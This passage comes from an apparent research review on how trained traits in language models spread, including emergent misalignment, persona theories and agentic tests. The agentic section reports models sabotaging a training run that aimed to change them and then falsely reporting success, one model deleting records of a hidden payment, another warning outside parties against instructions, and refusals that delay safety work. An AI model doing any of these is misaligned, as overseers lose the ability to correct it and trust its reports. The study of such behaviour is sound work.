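### Training on beneficial traits

If narrow training toward bad behaviour can make a model worse in general, training toward good behaviour might make it better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote conversations around 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, set in 12 domains from law to games. They trained one model on an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture and another, using the same amount of computing power, on a mixture in which conversations that rewarded the beneficial traits replaced 5% of the original.

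| Change to the 5% | Tests | Better than comparison model | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial traits in all domains | 53 | 44 (30 significantly) | 3 |
| Beneficial behaviour in health conversations only | 19 | 17 (14 significantly) | 1 |
| Same conversations, rewards for general helpfulness | 10 | None significantly | Not reported |

The most striking result came from health-only training, which contained no beneficial-trait examples about programming yet raised the model's score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks from 0.136 to 0.400. As the last row shows, the conversations produced no significant improvement without rewards for beneficial behaviour, so the gains came from what the training rewarded.

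Unlike Hunter and colleagues' study, this one trained 15 traits at once, and several of its tests measure something close to one of them. For example, a truthfulness trait overlaps with a test of deception, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The results are therefore strong evidence that good behaviour learned in one context carries over to others, but weaker evidence that one trait carries over to another.

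Part of the improvement comes from the trained model refusing more requests. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. On questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.11 on average. But seven of the 20 tests measure the trained traits directly. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and there was almost no difference on tests of scheming (+0.002) and of deception in the model's written reasoning (−0.003). On those two, the trained model's advantage seems to have come mostly from refusing more often.

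The study also includes a small analysis across 13 OpenAI models. Their scores on 33 alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.107, and the first principal component explained 28% of the variance, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. In Petrova and Burden's table of models from nine developers, the average correlation was 0.54. The shared-recipe explanation predicts a gap like this, because differences in effort between labs can't produce correlations among one lab's models. However, the two studies used different tests, and correlations from 13 models are very imprecise.

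Training on a few traits improved scores on most of the tests, which someone might not have expected from those weak correlations alone.

Spillover also depends on what a model has learned before. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice, one that had been through beneficial-trait training and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Both became much worse at health questions, with scores on one benchmark falling by 0.31 and 0.35. On general alignment questions, the first model's score fell by only 0.07, while the second's fell by 0.46, a typical case of emergent misalignment. The comparison doesn't show that the beneficial traits made the difference, since ordinary reinforcement learning might also have protected the first model.

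### Spillover that an average hides

Spillover can differ between contexts, so a test that averages over them may miss it. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models to avoid gender bias, then tested them for other kinds of bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In one question, two parents must choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model is asked which teacher is good. In the *ambiguous* version, the text gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is that no one can tell. The other version describes experience and reviews that settle the question.

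Over all questions, accuracy improved for every kind of bias in every model. The results for bias about physical appearance, in per cent correct before and after the training, show what that average concealed:

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough information | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8 → 77.8 | 47.3 → 72.5 | 68.7 → 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 → 43.3 | 68.0 → 88.2 | 62.8 → 65.7 |
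| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1 → 85.7 | 66.9 → 75.6 | 77.5 → 80.7 |

After gender training, the models became better at answering questions about appearance when an answer existed, but more likely to guess when none did. Guessing here means judging strangers by their looks without evidence, which a fairness test should catch, but the overall improvement in the last column hides it. Paraschou and colleagues compare the pattern to Simpson's paradox, although only one of the two subgroups moved against the overall trend.

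The evidence is strongest for Mistral and Llama. Qwen's decline is about 19 questions out of 788, and its published statistics include an impossible p-value above 1. The training and test questions come from the same benchmark, so some of the gains may reflect familiarity with its format. Mistral often failed to answer in the required form before training but rarely failed to do so afterwards.

### The persona selection model

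The most developed explanation of why traits are coupled inside a model is the *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues. In this account, a model learns to portray characters in pretraining and forms from them a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like. Each post-training example is then evidence about which hypothesis is right, making characters who would give that answer more likely and others less likely. One can therefore predict an example's effect by asking what sort of character would respond that way.

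A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this produces emergent misalignment. Suppose the Assistant could be one of three characters, and a training example shows it slipping a security flaw into code without being asked. The last column is each character's starting probability multiplied by the chance that the character would write the flaw, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%.

| Character | Starting probability | Chance of writing the flaw | Probability after one example |
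|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 98% | 0.1% | 23% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 5% | 18% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 59% |

In the stories and conversations that a model learns from, malicious characters also lie, threaten and want power. When training on an example makes a malicious character more likely, all of those traits rise together, even if the example was only about code. On this account, the trait structure within a model reflects which traits occur together in the characters of its pretraining text.

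This account also explains some results from the previous section. Inoculation prompting works because writing flawed code is not evidence of malice when a user asked for it. Some models misbehave only when a trigger is present because models retain a range of characters after training, and the context of a conversation helps select among them. Marks and colleagues say that the Assistant need not be one coherent character in every context.

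In the discussion below the post by Marks and colleagues, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so if flawed code had *not* made models malicious, the theory would have seemed to predict that too. With the invented numbers, where careless characters start at 10% and malicious ones at 0.1%, carelessness is the most likely explanation after a single flaw, at 78%. But training uses many examples, and after three of them the malicious character is at 91%, because it is ten times as likely as the careless one to write each flaw. The prediction therefore depends on whether the flaws look deliberate. One of the post's writers replied that they do, since the code adds a vulnerability for no apparent reason. The reader disagreed, pointing out that such mistakes are common in real code.

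Hunter and colleagues tested whether Claude could predict spillover in advance when given different theories, including the persona account. Its forecasts using the persona account were no better than those it made without a theory. The study tested what Claude could derive from the account, and someone who knew which characters the pretraining text contains might do better. But the result suggests that the persona account, in its present form, is better at explaining spillover than at predicting it.

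### The Assistant Axis

Evidence from inside the models further supports the persona account. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues cite a study in which one internal feature of GPT-4o strongly controlled emergent misalignment and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. They also cite work in which the same internal directions, for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, responded to both system prompts and fine-tuning. That would help explain why system prompts predict the spillover from fine-tuning fairly well.

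Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a wider range of characters. They asked three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged each model's internal activity over its answers in each role, then ran a principal component analysis with the roles in place of people.

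The main component separated roles that resemble the Assistant, such as reviewer and consultant, from fantastical ones such as bard and ghost. The models' normal behaviour was close to one end of this component. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the main component again separated Assistant-like traits, such as calm and methodical, from their opposites, such as flippant and bitter.

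The main component was very similar in all three models. The roles' positions along it correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair. (This is a different statistic from the 0.92 congruence for the behavioural factors, which compares loadings of measured traits.) The later components were less similar. On the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. On the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component was almost unrelated to theirs.

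Lu and colleagues define the *Assistant Axis* as the difference between a model's normal internal activity and its average activity when playing roles. Pushing this activity away from the Assistant end made models more likely to take on other identities, so the axis influences behaviour as well as describing it. They also found nearly the same components in Gemma's base model, although that model was processing the chat model's answers instead of writing its own.

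They conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of this space but ties it there only loosely. That fits the drift toward the base model in Hunter and colleagues' experiments. If one main direction separates the Assistant from everything else, any training that loosens the tie will shift many traits together, in similar ways across models. Neither study tested whether the drift runs along the Assistant Axis.

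### What the spillover results leave unexplained

Hunter and colleagues call the persona selection model "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive. The clearest difficulty is that the side effects on other traits depend on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning pushed the same models toward the same traits, but their side effects correlated at only 0.42. If training a trait selects a type of character, the side effects shouldn't depend much on the method.

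A defender of the theory could reply that the two methods give the model different evidence. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies answers written mostly by Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas reinforcement learning reinforces the model's own answers. The two sets of answers may suggest different characters. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that predicting the side effects requires working out which character each set of answers suggests, not just knowing the name of the trait.

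Asymmetry is just as much a problem for the theory. Suppose honesty-humility and narcissism correlate at −0.4 across characters. In the simplest version of the theory, evidence that raises either trait by one standard deviation lowers the other by 0.4 standard deviations. How much training one trait shifts the other should then be one of the best predictors of the shift in the reverse direction. For supervised fine-tuning it was the worst predictor, even after the researchers excluded uninformative cases in which a trait had no room to move.

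The spillover study also found a less tidy internal structure than the Assistant Axis. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues recorded how fine-tuning on each of 24 traits changed the internal activity of a small Qwen base model. About half the size of each change lay along one shared direction. Once they removed that direction, traits that pull behaviour in opposite directions were no more opposed internally than random pairs. Of the six behavioural factors in that version, only empathy reappeared inside the model more clearly than expected by chance.

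It is also unclear how much of the remaining spillover could be explained. The researchers ran each combination only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary with a different random seed. Some of the gap between 0.71 and a perfect forecast may be chance variation between runs, and some may come from the training examples, which carry cues about more traits than the one they target. Repeating a few dozen of the runs would show how much is due to chance. Isolating the effect of the examples would take several independently written sets for each trait.

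## Which level predicts how a model will generalize

Petrova and Burden found one factor by comparing models, and Hunter and colleagues found three by altering each of three models. The studies differ in almost every other respect too, so this doesn't establish that good behaviour has one factor across models and three within them.

| | Petrova and Burden | Hunter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One row of data | A finished model (24 in all) | An altered version of a model (73 to 89 for each of three models) |
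| Traits in the factor analysis | 37 kinds of good behaviour under pressure | 19 traits, mostly of personality and moral outlook |
| Judge | Claude Opus 4.5, grading quality from 1 to 5 | GPT-5.6-luna, grading amount from 0 to 100 |
| Result | One factor, 60% of the variance | Three factors, about half of the variance |
| Loading of self-preservation | −0.11 | −0.07 on the nearest factor |

The sharpest conflict is over cooperation. Nearly all of the good behaviours rise together across models, but cooperation training made all three of Hunter and colleagues' models more willing to help with harmful requests. Neither factor analysis covers both cooperation and compliance with harmful requests. Petrova and Burden did not test cooperation, and Hunter and colleagues left out compliance because they regard it as a safety behaviour, not a personality trait.

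Hunter and colleagues' approach may also hide a general factor. They subtracted each method's average change before the analysis, which removed drift. If a model's traits mainly move together, this may have removed much of that movement too.

Other experiments on altered models found changes much closer to a single dimension. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment. Before and after training, they scored the models on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and help with weapons of mass destruction. They left out test questions from the subject area of the training data, so a model trained on flawed code was not scored on writing malware. The changes in scores had about 1.63 effective dimensions out of a possible eight, so the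 misbehaviours mostly rose and fell together. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly became misaligned.

Some of this unity may come from the scoring, which counts a refusal as a good answer on four of the eight behaviours. Refusing less would by itself worsen a model's scores on all four. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment could also have very different profiles, which a single score would hide.

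Still, training a model on harmful examples seems to shift its traits almost in unison, while pushing it toward single, mostly harmless traits makes them shift in separate groups. The number of factors inside a model may therefore depend on how researchers alter it.

### One set of tests at both levels

A fair comparison would run the same tests on many models, on one model in many contexts, and on copies of that model, each trained toward a different trait. No published study appears to have done this.

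Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, come closest, although they compared self-reports with behaviour and did not study the links among many traits. They gave 11 models questionnaires and four behavioural tasks. For each task, a model faced 54 conditions that combined different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts with two contrasting policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. The researchers then split each relationship into two slopes:

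$$y_{m,i} = \beta_0 + \beta_{within}\,(x_{m,i} - \bar{x}_m) + \beta_{between}\,\bar{x}_m + e_{m,i}$$

Here $x_{m,i}$ is model *m*'s self-rating in condition *i*, $\bar{x}_m$ is its average self-rating, and $y_{m,i}$ is its behaviour. The slope $\beta_{within}$ measures how a model's behaviour differs when it rates itself higher than usual, and $\beta_{between}$ measures how behaviour differs between models with higher and lower average self-ratings.

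| Self-rating | Behaviour | Within a model | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to follow a risk policy | Following it in a card game | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Intention to follow a policy on deferring to others | Following it when others disagree | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Attitude to a policy on stating confidence | Following it when answering questions | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Intention to follow a policy on sorting words | Following it in a test of stereotypes | −0.63 | −0.03 |
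| Neuroticism | Caution in the card game | About 0 | 0.63 |

A link between self-description and behavior can appear at either level without appearing at the other. Models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks on average, but changes in one model's self-rating did not predict its caution. On the test of stereotypes, a model that stated a stronger intention than usual to avoid bias then gave more stereotyped answers, but there was almost no link between stated intention and stereotyped answers across models.

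These slopes are fragile. The between-model slopes rest on 11 models, and the neuroticism result is the best of eight trait-task combinations the researchers tried. The within-model slopes come from conversations in which the model could see its questionnaire answers. When the researchers moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation, the link with deferring to others disappeared, but the link with stereotypes remained. Another analysis of the stereotype test compared matched runs under the two policies and found only a weak relationship (0.16).

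### Choosing among finished models

Which level matters depends on what someone wants to predict.

| Prediction | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Which existing model will suit a new use | Scores of many models on tests close to that use |
| Whether one model's good conduct in chat carries over to agentic work | Many runs of that model, as an agent, on similar jobs |
| What further training will change | A trial on a copy of the model, with a control copy |
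| What a lab's next model will be like | Scores of the lab's successive models |

Comparisons across models suit the first prediction best, because the buyer takes the model as it is. Suppose a hospital cares about a behaviour that Petrova and Burden didn't test, and this behaviour correlates with each of their 37 at the average of 0.54. It would correlate at about 0.73 with a model's average score on all 37. Using that score to predict the new behaviour would reduce the typical error by about 30%, compared with guessing the same value for every model. This is useful, but the hospital should still run its own test.

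The general score also does little to distinguish models of similar rank, since those ranked 6th to 18th differ by only 0.55 points on the five-point scale. The best model overall may be the wrong one for a particular job. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first with 4.66 but scored only 4.03 for resisting attacks, so a company that expects hostile users should consider that category separately.

The format of a test can matter more than its subject. Contreras's rated statements and multiple-choice scenarios ranked the 25 models in unrelated ways (average correlation −0.07). For a buyer who wants to know how a model handles customers, transcripts of customer conversations are therefore better evidence than a questionnaire.

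A correlation across models can also change as new models arrive. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks of agent safety on models from 12 organisations. Among the original 21 models, more capable ones tended to be less safe on one measure, with a correlation of −0.45. Among 19 models added later, the correlation was 0.07, so the first figure would have been misleading for the newer models.

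### From chat to agentic work

Across-model structure is little help in judging whether one model will still behave well in a new setting. Even if models that behave well in chat usually behave well as agents, a particular model can be an exception, like the models that refused in chat but complied when using tools. Training can help good behavior carry over. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model became less deceptive in a test of tool use, even though they had not trained it to behave well when using tools.

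Experiments with agents suggest that misconduct is often specific to a model and a scenario. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models through a simulated AI lab, 20 times each. A team wants to remove internal representations linked to introspection from a model, and the agent has objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid it in 11. In one, it planted a file of zeros so that the training run changed nothing, then reported a routine success. Gemini 3.5 Flash interfered in eight runs but always told the team.

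One model can also behave differently from run to run, so a single run can be a poor guide to the others. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000 that investors don't know about. In one run, GPT-5.5 deleted the record of the payment when asked. In a second, it refused to send the investors a misleading notice. In a third, it sent the notice, found more evidence and then, against the founder's instructions, warned the company's lawyer and the investors.

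The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on what testers count as misconduct. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports no research sabotage by three Claude models in simulated lab work, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in eight of 20 runs, though always openly. AISI also found that Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with certain safety research tasks. Refusals usually score well in chat tests, but in a lab they can delay safety work.

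Models may also notice that they are being tested. AISI built a realistic imitation of a coding agent's environment, and models could not reliably tell ordinary tasks in it from real use, but they could still pick out the alignment tests when asked. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, no simulation can fully show how it behaves in real work. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in an evaluation, but it hid its interference only slightly more often in those runs than in the others.

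### Forecasting further training

For someone who plans to train a model further, the relevant evidence is an experiment on that model or a similar one. The general factor suggests that training for one good trait will improve the rest, but the cooperation result shows how that can fail. Forecasts based on human personality can also be wrong. Hunter and colleagues found that training models to sound more certain lowered their agreeableness by 2.2 standard deviations on average, while the human-based forecast was close to zero.

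The trial needs a control copy trained on harmless data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models trained on 5,400 examples of flawed code with copies trained on secure code, and counted only the difference as misalignment. The paper cites an earlier finding that even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in some models. In a before-and-after comparison, that increase would have looked like an effect of the flawed code.

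The trial should also use the same method as the planned intervention. Hunter and colleagues predicted one model's side effects from those the same method had on the other models, and their predictions correlated with the actual side effects at 0.83 for system prompts and 0.63 for reinforcement learning. Predictions from a different method were less accurate. A lab that plans to use reinforcement learning would therefore learn less from a quick trial of supervised fine-tuning than from one of reinforcement learning.

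### Guessing a lab's next model

A lab's next model hasn't been tested yet and usually comes from new training, not just an adjustment of the last model, so the best guide to it is the lab's record. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that, after adjusting for capability, the organisation that built a model accounted for about 34% of the variation in ranks on one safety measure and 57% on the other. The correlation between capability and safety was positive within some organisations and negative within others, so we can't tell whether the next model will be safer just from knowing that it will be more capable.

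Some traits persist across a lab's models much longer than others. Zhao and colleagues found that almost every OpenAI model scored below average on Planful, the tendency to announce the next step. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the two highest scorers on Responsible, the factor for polite and collaborative wording, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were among the lowest. Claude versions 4.0 to 4.5 were among the most energetic models, and Opus 4.8 was among the least. Predictions based on Anthropic's earlier models would have been wrong on both factors.

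Misconduct can jump around between versions as well. In Lynch and colleagues' lab scenario, successive Opus models interfered in different numbers of runs:

| Model | Runs with unauthorised interference, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 |

Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models and that they developed the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5. But the drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is too large to be noise, since their 95% intervals (about 43–82% and 3–30%) don't overlap. Extrapolating the rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would not have predicted this drop.

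### Accuracy on the line

Machine learning has a closely related puzzle about ability, since a model that recognises animals in ordinary photographs may do worse on photographs from new places. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar data and on shifted data of this kind. On variants of standard image collections, satellite pictures and wildlife photographs, the models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data. This relationship was strong and held across different model designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. A buyer could therefore often choose the model with the best ordinary test score and expect it to do best elsewhere too.

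The relationship was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for a set of tissue samples used in cancer detection. Damien Teney and colleagues later found real data on which models that did better on familiar examples did worse on shifted ones (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022). They argued that earlier studies could miss such cases because they compared too narrow a selection of models.

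Fine-tuning can break the pattern too. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Ananya Kumar and colleagues compared retraining a whole pretrained image model with retraining only its last layer. Averaged over ten data sets, retraining the whole model gave accuracy about 2 percentage points higher on familiar data but about 7 points lower on shifted data. Judging only by the line across models, one would have expected the gain on familiar data to bring a gain on shifted data.

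The parallel with traits is imperfect, because a classifier's accuracy on two sets of photographs measures one ability twice, whereas honesty and refusal are different traits. But if even one ability can improve on one kind of data while getting worse on another, we have less reason to assume that a correlation between two traits will persist through training.

### The same recipe, different results

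Even models trained the same way can generalize differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random details, such as the order of the training examples. On ordinary test questions, their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor" (it doesn't), their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

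Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named the general problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Many different models can fit the training data equally well and score equally well on the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues found this problem in medical imaging and other fields.

This limits what we can predict from any table of models. When models differ widely in quality, ordinary scores are a good guide to how they will generalize. The 100 copies of BERT had nearly the same ordinary scores, so those scores could not be used to predict which copies would fail. Several of Petrova and Burden's tests may have a similar problem. The average score for refusing harmful content was 4.65 out of 5, so the test separates few of the best models, and any important differences between them may appear only in unfamiliar situations.

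It is unclear how much this variation affects the traits of current models. Domingues and colleagues, like Hunter and colleagues, ran each combination only once. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* averaged each model's result over several random seeds before testing whether larger models are more susceptible. Reporting the spread over seeds as well as the average would show a lab whether it can rely on a single trial run. Labs rarely train a large model twice with the same recipe, so outsiders usually see only one model from each recipe.

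### A shared cause or uniform effort

A general factor could be more than a summary of past scores if something inside models causes it. For example, a lab's training might give a model a good character, which would show up in its honesty, refusal and resistance to manipulation. Petrova and Burden suggest that a general score might predict how a model behaves in untested situations, and that testers could save money by measuring a few well-chosen behaviours.

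Training experiments give this view some support. Jagadeesh and colleagues left all health and science conversations out of one version of their beneficial-trait training, and the model still improved on tests of health and mental health. The near-single dimension in Domingues and colleagues' results gives similar support for bad behaviour. Both results are hard to explain if each trait is a separate habit that a lab has to train on its own.

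The other view is that the factor mainly reflects how much work each lab put into safety. The weak correlations among OpenAI's own models fit this. Jagadeesh and colleagues' overall score for beneficial traits did correlate at 0.85 with a test of factual accuracy and at 0.84 with a test of deception, but its average correlation with all the alignment tests was only 0.25. When several dozen correlations are computed across a handful of models, the highest will be high partly by chance.

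A shared character and uniform effort could both partly explain the scores, because a lab might improve many traits by shaping one character. Suppose a developer trains a model hard on five behaviours that testers use as stand-ins for the other 32. If a shared character drives the scores, the other 32 should improve too. If uniform effort drives them, only the five will improve, and they will stop predicting the other 32 just as developers start to rely on them.

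The evidence so far suggests that large shifts toward clearly good or clearly bad conduct have a shared cause, while narrower changes, such as more cooperation or more certainty, involve separate traits. Self-preservation belongs with the narrower cases, so a developer who relied on the general score to track it would have no warning if harmless training increased self-preservation.
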